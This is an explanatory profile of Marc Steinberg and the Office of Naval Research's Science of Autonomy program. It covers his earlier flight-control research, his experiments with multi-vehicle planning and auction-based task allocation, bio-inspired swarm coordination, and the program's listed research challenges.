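# Marc Steinberg and the Office of Naval Research's Science of Autonomy Program

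## Who is Marc Steinberg, and what does an ONR program officer do?

Marc Steinberg is a program officer at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science and technology for the US Navy and Marine Corps. Since 2009 he has run Science of Autonomy, a program that funds general methods for letting machines choose their own actions toward a goal, without a person directing each step. The machines are mostly unmanned vehicles that work in the air, on land, and on or under the sea. As program officer, Steinberg chooses research problems and judges who should get funding to work on them. Before taking the job, he spent two decades as a researcher in the Navy's own laboratories, where his work included studying how to keep an aircraft flying after it has lost part of its controls.

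### ONR and its program officers

Congress created ONR in August 1946 to "plan, foster and encourage scientific research" to support future naval power. The office now typically invests about $1.8 billion a year in research and its support, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Focus Area Forum Overview*, the slides from a 2024 briefing for prospective applicants. Steinberg works in Code 351, the Naval Air Platforms division, but the same slides describe his focus as "ONR-wide", and the program's applications include surface, undersea, ground and amphibious systems as well as aircraft.

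The US Defense Department sorts research in its budget by how close it is to being used. Basic research (budget category 6.1) is meant to produce general knowledge, while applied research (category 6.2) is meant to produce knowledge that serves a military need. For fiscal 2024, the Navy Department requested $637.2 million for basic research and about $1.03 billion for applied research, together well under one percent of its $255.8 billion request.

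Science of Autonomy funds both. According to the Office of Naval Research's public web page for the program, *Science of Autonomy*, basic research should have broad implications and not serve the needs of one type of vehicle. Applied research tests whether such results hold up at the distances, speeds and levels of uncertainty of real naval operations. For example, basic research might prove that fifty small robots with short-range radios will spread out to cover an area evenly, and applied research might then check whether they still do so when currents push them around and half their messages are lost.

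A program officer runs one portfolio of basic and applied research, and has more say over it than over ONR's later-stage work. The staff of the Chief of Naval Operations selects the projects that bring new technology into existing acquisition programs, and the Chief of Naval Research selects the large experimental prototypes.

Program officers begin to influence research before anyone applies, through the list of topics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science fairly described the job when it honored one of Steinberg's colleagues, Thomas McKenna, for "setting and shepherding the research agenda" in AI and computational neuroscience at ONR (Duffie, 2024, *ONR Program Officer Named AAAS Fellow for 'Visionary Leadership'*).

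A researcher seeking funding first sends a white paper, a short outline of the proposed work. The researcher writes a full proposal only if the idea fits ONR's goals, and that proposal can still fail a technical review. The program officer judges the science and its naval use, and a contracting officer then examines the costs, negotiates and makes the award.

ONR does not restrict communication between program officers and applicants at any stage. In its long-range announcement for fiscal 2018, it "strongly encouraged" researchers to contact the person responsible for a topic before preparing a proposal. An officer can therefore influence a proposal before it is written, or save a researcher from writing one that has no chance. ONR also scrutinizes its officers' work through peer reviews of its basic and applied portfolios, which assess scientific quality, contributions and risk.

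In fiscal 2023, ONR as a whole received 1,634 submissions from 638 applicants and awarded 876 new grants and 234 new contracts. Grants generally support the least mature ideas, and ONR assumes that grant reports will be public. Contracts cover somewhat more developed technology and can restrict what the researchers release.

### The funding vocabulary

ONR invites research proposals on wide themes through a standing public call, the long-range Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), and issues a new one every October 1. The fiscal 2023 BAA covers work from basic research to advanced technology development, but excludes the purchase of engineering support services. An ordinary award from a program officer's portfolio runs for one to four years at $100,000 to $300,000 a year.

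When ONR wants narrower work, it can publish a special notice, a short announcement that names specific topics and deadlines under a standing BAA. For example, the Office of Naval Research's *Special Program Announcement for 2013* (December 2012) lists five autonomy topics and names Steinberg as a contact, in a listing labeled "Cancellation". More recently, ONR has also used "BAA Calls" for specific interest areas, and it issued eleven in fiscal 2023.

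Much larger university grants come through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a defense-wide program that pays university teams to work on set topics. The Department of Defense calls the work "high-risk basic research", and ONR sponsors the program with the Army and Air Force research offices. A MURI award averages about $1.5 million a year for three to five years.

The program page and special notices are unsigned ONR documents that list Steinberg as the contact, so they are good evidence of what the office wanted to fund. His signed papers and talks are better evidence of his own views.

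### Twenty years in naval laboratories

The fullest account of Steinberg's career is the short biography in *Science of Autonomy*, Penn State's announcement of a March 2023 seminar. He held several positions in the naval laboratory system over 20 years and reached the level of technical fellow. His subjects included neural networks, knowledge-based AI, autonomous control, aviation safety, the prediction of equipment failures, and reconfigurable control, which rearranges itself when something breaks. Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers gave him an award for contributions to aerospace safety, and several of his papers won prizes from engineering societies.

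In an early paper, *Development and simulation of an F/A-18 fuzzy logic automatic carrier landing system*, Steinberg (1993) designed a system to land a Navy fighter on a ship automatically. He was then at the Naval Air Warfare Center in Warminster, Pennsylvania. Such landings are difficult because the ship moves, the air behind it is turbulent, and the sensor readings are delayed and noisy. Fuzzy logic handles these conditions with graded rules, so that a descent can count as "somewhat too fast" and call for a moderate correction. Steinberg placed six sets of these rules inside a conventional control structure to combine a pilot's know-how with standard automatic control. In simulation, he compared the system with the F/A-18's more conventional landing system and found signs of "significant benefits" in both guidance and control.

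### Keeping a damaged aircraft controllable

In 1977 an elevator on Delta Air Lines flight 1080 jammed at 19 degrees. The pilot had no indication of what had gone wrong, but worked out how to fly with the remaining controls and landed safely. Reconfigurable flight control is meant to give the flight computer that ability.

The computer follows a control law, a rule that turns the pilot's commands and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. A simplified version of one method, dynamic inversion, shows why damage is so troublesome. Write the aircraft's motion as

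ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u

where x holds quantities such as the roll and pitch rates, u holds the positions of the control surfaces, f is what the aircraft would do with those surfaces centered, and G is how strongly each surface acts on each motion. Let v be the motion the pilot wants. If the designer knows f and G, and there are as many independent controls as motions to control, the computer can choose

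u = G⁻¹(v − f)

and the aircraft then does exactly what the pilot asked: ẋ = v.

If the aircraft loses one stabilator, half of its moving horizontal tail, the true G changes, but the computer still inverts the old one. A command that used to produce pure pitch now also rolls the aircraft, and the pilot's corrections pass through the same wrong formula.

An adaptive control law has to correct for this in flight. Indirect methods estimate the new f and G from sensor readings and use them in place of the old ones. Direct methods adjust the controller until the error shrinks, without updating the model. With both methods, the aircraft has to move enough to reveal what has changed. The control surfaces can only move so far and so fast, so a law that overreacts will command deflections beyond those limits.

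By 2001 engineers had many candidate control laws. In *Comparison of intelligent, adaptive, and nonlinear flight control laws*, Steinberg (2001) tested seven of them, including a conventional baseline, in the same simulation of a high-performance aircraft, with turbulence and limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces could move. The failures included one or more lost surfaces, an actuator "hardover" (the actuator drives a surface to its limit and holds it there) and an oscillating stabilator. In *High-fidelity simulation testing of intelligent and adaptive aircraft control laws*, Steinberg and Page (2002) tested a partly different set of seven on a more realistic simulator.

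| Control law | How it works | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled dynamic inversion (baseline) | Inverts a stored model that varies with flight condition | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect adaptive dynamic inversion | Re-estimates the model in flight, then inverts it | Yes | Yes |
| Fuzzy logic | Applies graded if-then rules | Yes | Yes |
| Variable structure | Switches its control action to force the error down even when the model is wrong | Yes | Yes |
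| Neural network | Learns to compensate for what the model gets wrong | One version | Two versions |
| Adaptive backstepping | Builds the controller in stages and keeps each stage stable | Yes | No |
| Indirect adaptive model predictive control | Re-estimates the model and plans a short way ahead with it | Yes | No |
| Direct and indirect hybrid | Adjusts the controller and the model together | No | Yes |

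Neither abstract contains a ranking, so the test design is the interesting part. An engineer who tunes and tests a controller on the same simulator may only be measuring how well the controller fits that simulator. In 2001 Steinberg made the design model and the test model substantially different. In 2002 he and Anthony Page went further. They took control laws developed on a low-fidelity simulator and produced every reported result on a high-fidelity one that differed significantly from it. Science of Autonomy's applied funding now goes to the same question on a larger scale, whether a method that worked in an easy setting still works in a harder one.

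Both studies were done only in simulation. Engineers had flight-tested a related idea by 2005, with Page as the Navy's technical representative on the contract. They added a corrective layer to an F/A-18's existing control law and simulated failures of the right stabilator and the right aileron over four flights. According to *Retrofit Reconfigurable Control Systems* (2005), slides from a meeting of the engineering society SAE, pilot comments put general handling at 5 to 6 without the layer and 3 to 4 with it, on a scale where lower is better. Four flights is a small sample, and it is unclear whether Steinberg was involved.

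### The move to ONR

Steinberg joined ONR between 2002 and 2009. In 2002 he and Page gave their address as the Flight Controls Branch of the Naval Air Systems Command at Patuxent River, Maryland, and by 2009 he was at ONR as the first program officer of Science of Autonomy. Penn State gives no date for the move, but if his 20 years in laboratories came just before it, he started there between about 1982 and 1989.

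He appears to still hold the post. In April 2026, the Office of Naval Research listed "Mr. Marc Steinberg" as the program's officer and contact. Penn State has called him "Dr.", as has the University of Maryland on an undated speakers page for an autonomy summit, but neither mentions a doctoral degree. ONR's 2024 slides use "Mr." for Steinberg and "Dr." for many of his colleagues, so "Mr." is more likely correct.

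### Who runs the rest of ONR's autonomy work

Science of Autonomy is part of ONR's wider autonomy portfolio. Jason Stack managed that portfolio in 2019, with responsibility for strategy and investment across the office. Stack had joined ONR as a program officer in 2008, according to a biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. In *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (2019), a briefing to a National Academy of Sciences committee, Stack described Science of Autonomy as the portfolio's "broad basic research program" and treated applied work on naval missions and platforms separately.

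Stack also distinguished unmanned systems, in which the human has been removed or moved elsewhere, from autonomous systems, which adapt to the world as they operate. A remotely piloted aircraft, for example, is unmanned but not autonomous.

The same briefing distinguishes Steinberg's program from the Science of Artificial Intelligence program. Science of Autonomy concerns physical systems that sense, act and respond to unexpected events in the naval environment, and AI is only one of its tools, alongside control theory, biology and economics. Science of Artificial Intelligence concerns reasoning and decision-making across many naval problems, including those that don't involve vehicles. By 2023 Steinberg was also on the team that ran that program, so his responsibilities were no longer limited to physical systems.

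Other ONR program officers cover related areas. ONR's *Human Interaction with Autonomous Systems* describes McKenna's program in Code 341, which aims to develop robots that can work as teammates, including affordable humanoid robots for maintenance and firefighting aboard ships. ONR lists Michael Qin, in Code 342, as program officer for expeditionary robotics and autonomy. In Steinberg's department in 2024, Tom Boucher was in charge of weapons autonomy, including autonomous weapon payloads for unmanned boats, and Lee Mastroianni was in charge of swarms of mixed unmanned vehicles. Both worked in the weapons division, while Steinberg's program was grouped with air platforms.

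None of these people appears in ONR's listings as a manager of Science of Autonomy. The closest to a partner is Brian Holm-Hansen, who led a session on "Science of Autonomy and Controls" with Steinberg at the 2024 briefing, but Holm-Hansen's post was in flight dynamics and control. Older directories do not show whether Steinberg once shared the job. The 2013 and 2016 editions of ONR's *Contacts By Topic* list subjects without officers' names, and both include "Intelligent Autonomy" and "Autonomous Systems" but not Science of Autonomy.

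## What did Steinberg's papers on naval unmanned vehicles report?

In his flight-control research, Steinberg looked for ways to keep one damaged aircraft flying. By 2006 he was working on a larger version of the problem, which was how one control station could manage a team of unmanned vehicles when weather, breakdowns or new orders upset the plan. His papers from 2006 and 2008 report experiments with software that helps a person run such a team. In 2011 he surveyed a different approach that draws on how animals coordinate in groups.

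### Managing ten unlike vehicles

Steinberg described the Navy's Intelligent Autonomy program in a 2006 conference paper. The program was developing software to replan missions for up to ten unmanned vehicles, including aircraft (UAVs), surface boats (USVs) and undersea vehicles (UUVs). Engineers call such a team heterogeneous because its members differ in how they move, what they sense, how they communicate or how much they can do on their own.

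The software plans from the mission's objectives, priorities, constraints and rules of engagement. Suppose an operator gives a team the objective of finding a small boat in a strait. One priority might be to search the shipping lane before the shallows, and one constraint might be that each UUV has to surface every two hours to fix its position. The rules of engagement, which set out when and how military forces may act, might keep the UAVs away from a neutral coast. If one UAV's camera then fails, the software has to divide up the search again within the same limits.

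Differences between the vehicles make this much harder. Steinberg explained in an interview in AFCEA's *Military Considers the Human Factor in Independent Robots* that an undersea vehicle may be out of contact for hours, while a UAV may be in touch constantly. Developers had considered giving each team a safe zone to retreat to when something went wrong. A UAV could get there quickly, but a USV might need much longer, so a safety rule that works for the UAV could be useless for the USV.

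The 2006 paper also covers how the planning software interacts with the lower-level software for vision, obstacle avoidance and navigation. For example, a planner might send a boat down a narrow channel, only for the obstacle avoidance software to keep turning it back, a problem that wouldn't show up if the planner were tested alone.

### The experiments

The program's early experiments used medium- and high-fidelity vehicle simulations inside a virtual warfare environment. The software divided tasks among vehicles, replanned under constraints and worked out how a breakdown or other surprise would affect the plan. It also managed the operator's alerts. The interface was "mixed-initiative", so either the operator or the software could start a change.

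For trials outside the simulator, the researchers used inexpensive vehicles as surrogates for naval ones. In a river and a harbor, they used USVs and a buoy to demonstrate maritime situation awareness, the ability to keep track of activity on the surrounding water. In a separate demonstration, they used five types of small air and ground vehicles, each with its own low-level software. The researchers specified high-level objectives, which had to be converted into tasks that each type could carry out.

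Steinberg gave more figures in a short report to the Aerospace Control and Guidance Systems Committee, a group of flight-control engineers from government, industry and universities. The committee's *Final Agenda* (2007) lists his talk for March 1, 2007, at its 99th meeting in Boulder, Colorado. It gives his affiliation as the Naval Air Warfare Center's aircraft division, so he had probably not yet moved to ONR.

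Steinberg's *NAWCAD S&T Abstract* gave the program's target as 5 to 10 vehicles of 3 to 5 types, all run from a common control station. The team had thirteen organizations. Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, had simulated four UUVs and two UAVs together, which was enough vehicles to meet the target but too few types. Its software let the operator give guidance on how much risk to accept, and it could assess and reduce some risks automatically. The demonstration with small air and ground vehicles had enough types, but no boats or undersea vehicles.

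The University of California, Berkeley, flew four UAVs at Camp Roberts, a military training site in California. The aircraft had limited communications and used distributed control, in which each vehicle makes some of the decisions. The test is stronger evidence than a simulation that the coordination software could work on real aircraft, but it is less useful for judging whether they could find a target, because they may not have used a real sensor. According to the Berkeley group's slides, posted by UNOLS, an association of oceanographic institutions, the group's 2006 search flights used a "fake sensor". The group began using a real sensor in 2007, with a stationary target, and introduced a moving target in 2008. It is unclear whether the Camp Roberts test was one of the 2006 flights.

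Surrogates are useful because real hardware runs into problems that a simulator's designers may not think to include, such as late messages, glare on a camera or a boat that drifts while its computer is busy. They are also cheap enough to risk. But researchers can learn little from a small boat in a harbor about how a naval vehicle would perform after a week in heavy seas, or when an enemy is jamming its radio. A surface boat also can't reproduce the slow underwater communications of a UUV.

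### What seven operators can show

Steinberg wanted naval operators to evaluate the software often, to check that they understood what it was doing and had enough control over it. By the 2007 meeting, the program had 20 measures of how well people and machines performed together, and could adapt them for each demonstration. The Navy had run an evaluation with seven operators and planned more.

Seven people are enough to find common problems with an interface. If a display confuses 30% of operators, the chance that it will confuse at least one of seven is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. But a group this small can't show that a system is reliable, because even if all seven completed a task, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 35%, the upper 95% confidence bound. If the evaluators used all 20 measures and tested each for differences at the usual 5% significance level, they should also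 expect about one false positive. Steinberg's report gives no scores from the evaluation, so it is mainly useful as evidence that the program had naval users try its software while it was still changing.

He kept that emphasis after moving to ONR, where he managed two related projects. COSMIC was about finding ways for fewer people to coordinate more vehicles of different kinds. MIMIC was about how a person could teach a vehicle during a mission, for instance by showing it what to consider when choosing a new route. Steinberg said the hard technical challenge was getting the vehicle to generalize from the lesson without learning unwanted behavior. He told AFCEA that developers had often built the system first and added an interface later. "I think you need to really understand the role of the human," he said. By 2011 he had a master's degree in human factors engineering, the study of how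 people use technical systems.

### From components to a combined system

Much of the program's work was on separate components that would eventually have to run together. The University of Pennsylvania, for example, developed a component for planning secondary tasks. It used receding-horizon planning, in which the software plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part and then plans again. It also used sampling, testing only some of the possible plans. The university also worked on ways to verify multi-vehicle planning software.

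Lockheed Martin designed a way to combine its components with those of five partners in a system called ICARUS. Each component publishes information, such as a vehicle's position, and the components that need it subscribe to updates. This makes it easier to replace one planner with another without rewriting everything else. Steinberg reported that a limited version was working.

In August 2008 Lockheed used ICARUS in a Navy exercise in Virginia, with one UAV and one USV. Operators in a command center, in a mobile unit and on the ground passed control of the vehicles' sensors to one another, while the software replanned to meet their requests. Lockheed's program manager said in Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin demonstrates intelligent autonomous control of multiple unmanned systems* that ICARUS reduced operator workload, but the company gave no measurements. The exercise is good evidence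 that several users could share the system, but with only two vehicles it was a weak test of managing ten.

Steinberg had presented his own paper on the experiments two months earlier, at an unmanned-systems conference in San Diego run by the industry association AUVSI. The paper takes up about fifteen pages of the proceedings (AUVSI, 2008), which list him as the only author. Its title mentions experiments in flight and in the water, and includes human interfaces as well as autonomy, so the operator's side of the system was still a central part of the work.

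### Dividing the work by auction

Georgia Tech's part of the program offers the most detailed results. Its researchers used the contract net protocol, a method that the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, to decide which vehicle should do which task. Ulam, Endo and colleagues (2007), in *Integrated Mission Specification and Task Allocation for Robot Teams*, describe how it works:

1. A coordinator announces a task, such as tracking a boat at a certain position.
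2. Each vehicle that hears the announcement decides whether it can do the task. A UUV would refuse to track a truck.
3. The vehicles that can do it send bids, which say how suitable they are.
4. When time runs out, the coordinator awards the task to the best bidder.
5. If the winner breaks down or can no longer do the task, it cancels its contract and the coordinator holds another auction.

In Georgia Tech's system, a bid measures fitness for the task, so the highest bid wins. The same procedure works if bids measure costs, but then the lowest bid wins. The following invented example has two tasks and three vehicles, and each vehicle can take only one task.

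| | UAV | USV | UUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of task A | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Cost of task B | 5 | 12 | 14 |

Suppose the coordinator announces A first. The UAV wins it with a bid of 4. Only the USV and UUV are left for B, so the USV gets it with a bid of 12, and the total is 16. Giving A to the USV for 7 and B to the UAV for 5 would have lowered the total to 12. The auction didn't produce this assignment because it allocated one task at a time. If the coordinator had announced B first, the same rule would have produced it.

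A central planner with all six costs could easily find the best answer here. Computers can also quickly solve much larger problems of this kind, as long as each vehicle takes one task and the costs are fixed. The problem gets harder when vehicles do several tasks in sequence or when one task affects another. In its most general form it is NP-hard, meaning no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows.

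The auction's advantage is that it doesn't require information about future tasks. If the team discovers task B only after the UAV has started on A, the central planner would have had no reason to reserve the UAV for B either. Georgia Tech's system could also reopen a contract, so the USV might take over A and free the UAV for B if the UAV had not already done most of A.

The researchers built two versions. In one, the auction takes place before the mission, so the user can inspect and change the plan, but the assignments then stay fixed. In the other, vehicles bid during the mission and can respond to failures and new tasks. This version can't guarantee in advance that the team can finish the mission, and it needs fairly frequent communication, which is difficult for vehicles that spend hours underwater.

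Ulam, Endo and colleagues reported tests of both versions in a companion paper with the same main title. In a simulated mine-clearing mission, teams of two to six robots had to neutralize nine mines. Each robot's bid was one divided by its distance from the mine, so the nearest available robot won. Over 50 runs for each team size, the auction teams usually traveled about half as far as teams whose coordinator picked robots at random. Adding robots made the auction teams more efficient because a robot was more likely to be near each mine, while teams with randomly picked robots usually traveled farther as they grew.

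Random choice is a weak baseline, however. The researchers did not compare the auction with an optimal planner, so we can't determine from this result how much less efficient the auction was than an optimal plan.

The results also depend on what the bids measure. In a second mission, in which the robots had to intercept a boat, each robot bid the fraction of its maximum range that it would have left:

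bid = (range − distance) / range

The simulated USV had a range of 1,152 km and the UAV 144 km, and both had a top speed of 20 meters per second. If the USV is 40 km from the interception point and the UAV is 10 km away, the USV bids 0.97 and the UAV 0.93, so the USV wins even though the UAV would get there in about a quarter of the time. That makes sense if both can arrive before the target does and the team wants to save fuel, but it would be a bad rule if the team needed to arrive as soon as possible. In these tests, the auction teams used less fuel and also finished faster than the random ones.

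The researchers then made robots fail partway through the mine-clearing mission and compared the auction with a system that could not reassign a task once a robot had it. When robots broke down completely, the fixed system finished only 30% of its runs, and the auction system did much better. When robots merely slowed down, both systems finished every run in about the same time, because a new auction took around five time steps, which canceled out the benefit of finding a faster robot. Each set of failures had only ten runs, but the pattern is plausible because reassignment is most valuable when nobody would otherwise do the task.

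For the version that holds its auctions before the mission, the researchers estimated how long a user would need to set everything up. They added up standard times for mouse clicks, cursor movements and moments of thought. With n robots and τ tasks, their formulas give these times in seconds:

- Original system: 78.3 + 26.7n + 69.6nτ
- Auction system: 85.3 + 24.3τ

For ten robots and ten tasks, the predicted time is about two hours with the original system and five and a half minutes with the auction. The auction saves time because the user describes each task once and no longer programs each robot, so the second formula doesn't include n. These predictions come from a model of an ideal user. Real operators could be slower with both systems, but the difference is large enough that the auction would probably still be faster.

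### Why Steinberg turned to animals

An auction still needs someone to announce tasks and collect bids. In *Biologically-inspired approaches for self-organization, adaptation, and collaboration of heterogeneous autonomous systems*, Steinberg (2011) surveyed ways for vehicles to coordinate with less central direction. He was interested in surveillance and reconnaissance missions that quickly become too complex for traditional optimization, which searches for the plan that scores best on a mathematical measure.

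The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of sites. Three vehicles can divide ten sites and order their visits in about 240 million ways. With twenty sites, there are more than 500 billion billion ways. Good algorithms don't check every plan, but they still have to handle time limits, moving targets and paths around obstacles. Steinberg pointed out that these constraints arise at several levels, from how each vehicle moves to which vehicle gets which task. A plan also has to work despite uncertainty and lost messages, and the plan with the best predicted result may depend on a vehicle arriving exactly on time.

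Naval missions are especially difficult in this respect. In the abstract for his October 2011 talk in the University of Maryland's *Techno-Sciences Inc. Robotics Seminar Series*, Steinberg listed environments that vary from place to place and hour to hour, scarce resources, limited communications, very different vehicles, and diverse users who may not all want the same thing from a team.

Swarms avoid much of the planning. Each member reacts to its neighbors and surroundings, and the group's behavior emerges from these reactions. A fish can stay with its school without a map of it by matching the direction of nearby fish and keeping a small distance from them. A group of vehicles using similar rules could lose a member without computing a new plan, and adding vehicles would not overload a central computer. In ASU News' *Engineers seek out bio-inspired solutions*, Stephen Pratt, a biologist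 who worked with engineers on ONR-supported research, described the attractions as "robustness, scalability, and the ability to function without complex central control".

But simple reactions aren't enough when vehicles have to do different jobs. Suppose a UAV spots something that only a UUV can inspect, and a USV has to move into position to relay messages between them. If all three follow the same flocking rule, they will stay together when they need to separate. They need roles and a way to agree on who takes each one.

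This is probably why Steinberg's survey moved from fish, ants and flocks to the teamwork of mammals and birds with more advanced cognitive abilities. He looked to them for more complex forms of organization that could help teams and coalitions cover large areas. These animals also cooperate in groups of tens, which are much closer in size to a naval vehicle team than an ant colony is. The comparison is limited because such animals recognize one another and read one another's behavior, and engineers would have to build those abilities into the vehicles before they could copy the teamwork.

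### How a person could direct a swarm

Steinberg ended the survey with the question of how people would work with such groups. Three months later, in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011) cited him on its importance and tested several answers in simulation.

If a person has to direct each robot separately, the work grows with the number of robots. A swarm could break that link, because the person might influence a few members and let the rest respond. Goodrich and colleagues wrote each robot's next state, such as its position and velocity, as the sum of two parts:

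next state = f(own state, neighbors' states) + g(own state, operator's signal)

An ordinary robot has only the f part, so it responds to other robots but not directly to the operator. A leader has only the g part. The operator steers it, and other robots follow it. The operator also steers a predator, but it drives other robots away, as a sheepdog moves sheep. The researchers called a robot with both parts a stakeholder. It pulls the group toward what the operator wants while its neighbors pull it back toward the group.

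When robots switched to a special response as a leader or predator came near, leaders worked better than predators, but the switch changed the structure of the group. When the robots instead added the leader's influence to their normal behavior, the group kept its structure, but the operator needed more than one leader and the group could split. In some kinds of group, stakeholders kept their influence better than leaders did, apparently because they never lost contact with the robots they were trying to move.

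Groups were also more likely to hold together when each robot responded to a fixed number of nearest neighbors, however far away they were, than when it responded to every robot within a certain distance. The distance rule, however, allowed a wider range of group behavior. Designers of naval vehicles may not be able to choose between the two rules, since short-range radio and underwater links limit the distance over which vehicles can communicate.

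The simulations also assumed that nearby robots communicated perfectly and that the operator could always see where every robot was. Neither is likely at sea. An operator there may have to steer a group through a leader that has not yet received the last command, and rely on positions that are hours old.

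## Which problems did the program call unsolved?

Steinberg's 2011 survey ended with the question of how people could direct large groups of vehicles. ONR now lists that question as one of five basic research challenges on its Science of Autonomy web page. The others are how mixed teams organize themselves, how vehicles learn on long missions, how they act on what they sense, and how engineers can verify that they are safe. The page is undated, but it directs applicants to what appears to be the funding call for fiscal 2025.

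The abstract for Steinberg's 2023 seminar at Penn State describes the program's aims in the same words as ONR's page. He evidently presents the official agenda as his own subject, but the shared wording makes it impossible to tell which parts he wrote.

### What kind of method qualifies

ONR wants new methods that are "mathematically rigorous and/or grounded in general scientific principles", so a method only has to meet one of these criteria.

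A method is mathematically rigorous if researchers can prove something about it from stated assumptions. For example, suppose each boat in a group keeps replacing its estimate of the current with the average of its own estimate and its neighbors'. Mathematicians can prove that the estimates will converge, as long as information can travel between all the boats often enough, either directly or through other boats.

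A method can instead draw on a mechanism that applies to more than one machine, such as how bats locate prey from echoes or how people lose track of automation they rarely have to correct. Software that engineers tuned by trial and error until it worked on one boat would fail both tests if nobody could explain why it worked.

A rigorous method can still be useless at sea if its proof assumes that every boat always receives its neighbors' signals. ONR therefore also asks for relevance to naval conditions, such as long deployments with few staff and noisy, intermittent short-range communications.

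The program doesn't pay to develop advanced vehicles, sensors or communications hardware. A research team therefore has to find ways for underwater vehicles to cooperate over the poor communication links they have, rather than build a better modem. This restriction is probably a way of dividing up budgets more than a scientific claim. Stack, who ran ONR's wider autonomy portfolio, wrote in 2019 that autonomy "evolves concurrently with its physical embodiments", and listed new kinds of vehicles as a separate area of investment.

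### Teams that organize themselves

ONR wants teams of different vehicles to organize themselves and keep working as they gain or lose members. Communication is a major obstacle. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so undersea vehicles mostly use sound, which travels at about 1.5 km per second and carries little data. If each vehicle has an independent 50% chance of receiving a message, the chance that ten vehicles all receive it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so a plan that requires them all to switch tasks together would almost never start on time.

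Decentralized control avoids this problem because each vehicle decides from local information, but it makes the behavior of the whole group harder to predict. Designing that behavior is harder still, since the designer has to work backward from a group goal such as "guard this harbor" to rules that each vehicle can follow alone.

ONR asked for a "structure/hierarchy" that is also survivable, and these requirements can conflict. A leader can divide up a complex task, but a team that depends on its leader may fail if it loses that vehicle. If any vehicle can take over, every vehicle needs enough information and computing power to lead, and the cheaper ones in a mixed team may not have it.

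### Missions that outlast their information

The program's challenge on learning and reasoning includes missions that last much longer than the information available at launch stays valid. As an invented example, suppose half of a vehicle's prior information goes out of date every 10 days. The fraction still valid after t days is

V(t) = (1/2)^(t/10)

This gives 50% after 10 days, 12.5% after 30 and 1.6% after 60.

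Real information goes out of date at different rates. A chart of the seabed may stay accurate for years, while a ship's reported position may be useless within an hour. A plan usually depends on several facts, so it can go out of date faster than any one of them. If it needs three independent facts that each have the 10-day half-life, the chance that all three still hold after 10 days is one in eight.

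This complicates failure analysis done before launch. Engineers typically list the ways each part could fail and prepare a response. The response to a weak battery might be to head for the nearest recovery ship, but after 60 days the ship may have moved, and the vehicle may not have its new location.

A long mission also leaves more time for failures nobody anticipated. Suppose each vehicle has one such failure every 100 days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−t/100), which is 1% for a one-day mission and 45% for a 60-day mission. For ten vehicles over 60 days, it is above 99%. Engineers would have to make these failures about 600 times rarer to bring that down to 1%. A longer checklist is unlikely to achieve this, so the vehicles must be able to notice and handle problems no one prepared them for.

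Autonomous systems may also get little feedback to learn from. ONR mentions missions on which progress is hard to judge. For instance, an undersea vehicle that has found nothing for a month may be searching empty water, or its sonar may be faulty. Its operators may also have changed the goal in the meantime.

Commercial research may not solve these problems for the Navy. The Department of the Navy (2021) argued in its strategy for intelligent autonomous systems that long missions in hostile waters need adaptive behavior not found in commercial long-duration systems or shorter military missions.

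### Dividing the work between people and machines

ONR wants researchers to find new roles for people and machines and to develop scientific models of how they interact. Stack distinguished between two relationships that call for different designs. When software flags suspicious boats for an analyst, the machine supports the person, and the right amount of human control depends on the mission. When a technician has to free a stuck vehicle, the person supports the machine, and Stack's ideal is to need no technicians.

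ONR also wants machines to explain their capabilities to users. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be too long for a sailor on watch, and an undersea link may carry only a few words.

The operator and the vehicle have to understand each other. Suppose an operator tells a vehicle to stay clear of a ferry route and then loses contact with it for six hours. The vehicle has to work out whether the order still applies after the last ferry of the night, which depends on why the operator gave the order.

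### Acting on uncertain perception

ONR's challenge on perception includes choosing between exploring a wide area and exploiting what a vehicle has already found. Suppose an undersea vehicle hunting for mines picks up a faint sonar contact. Inspecting it would take two hours and have a 10% chance of revealing a mine, for an expected gain of 0.1 mines. If the vehicle usually finds one mine per 50 hours in new areas, two more hours of searching would yield only 0.04 mines on average, so the vehicle should inspect the contact.

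That choice depends on the 10% estimate being accurate. If the sonar software was trained on data from a different kind of seabed and the true chance is 3%, the vehicle should move on. The vehicle therefore needs a measure of how reliable its perception is. Suitable training data may also be scarce. Stack contrasted industry's large labeled collections of images and text with the Navy's "target-poor" data, which include sonar and magnetic readings.

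The vehicle also can't spend unlimited time on each contact, so ONR asks for fast "satisficing" decisions, which are good enough and don't require searching for the best option.

### From the laboratory to the sea

The program's applied research tests whether results from mathematics or simple laboratory experiments hold at naval scale and complexity, and a rough calculation shows why they might not.

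A coordination rule that works well for laboratory robots could be useless for undersea vehicles, because outdated positions can cause much larger errors relative to the vehicles' spacing. Suppose laboratory robots move at 0.2 meters per second, stay one meter apart, and receive one another's positions after a hundredth of a second. In that time a robot moves 2 millimeters, or 0.2% of the spacing. If undersea vehicles move at 2 meters per second, stay 15 km apart, and share positions every six hours, a vehicle can travel 43 km between updates, nearly three times the spacing.

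ONR wants systematic ways to measure safety, reliability, repeatability and competence at the mission. It also wants studies that compare new methods on naval problems, much as Steinberg compared flight control laws.

Simulation alone isn't enough to test an autonomous system. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic system for grabbing space debris that researchers tested in simulation and on a physical testbed. The tests showed that the hardware couldn't meet some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

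### How the agenda changed

Most of these problems have been on ONR's list for more than a decade. A page from its strategic plan, *Autonomy and Unmanned Systems*, archived in February 2013, groups ONR's objectives under four headings:

- human collaboration with unmanned systems
- perception and intelligent decision-making
- scalable and robust distributed collaboration
- intelligence enablers and architectures

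Stack's 2019 headings for Science of Autonomy closely match four of the five current challenges. Some of the wording has barely changed, including the request for vehicles that can "adjudicate" between exploration and exploitation. No single result could settle challenges this broad, so their continued presence on the list isn't good evidence that research has stalled.

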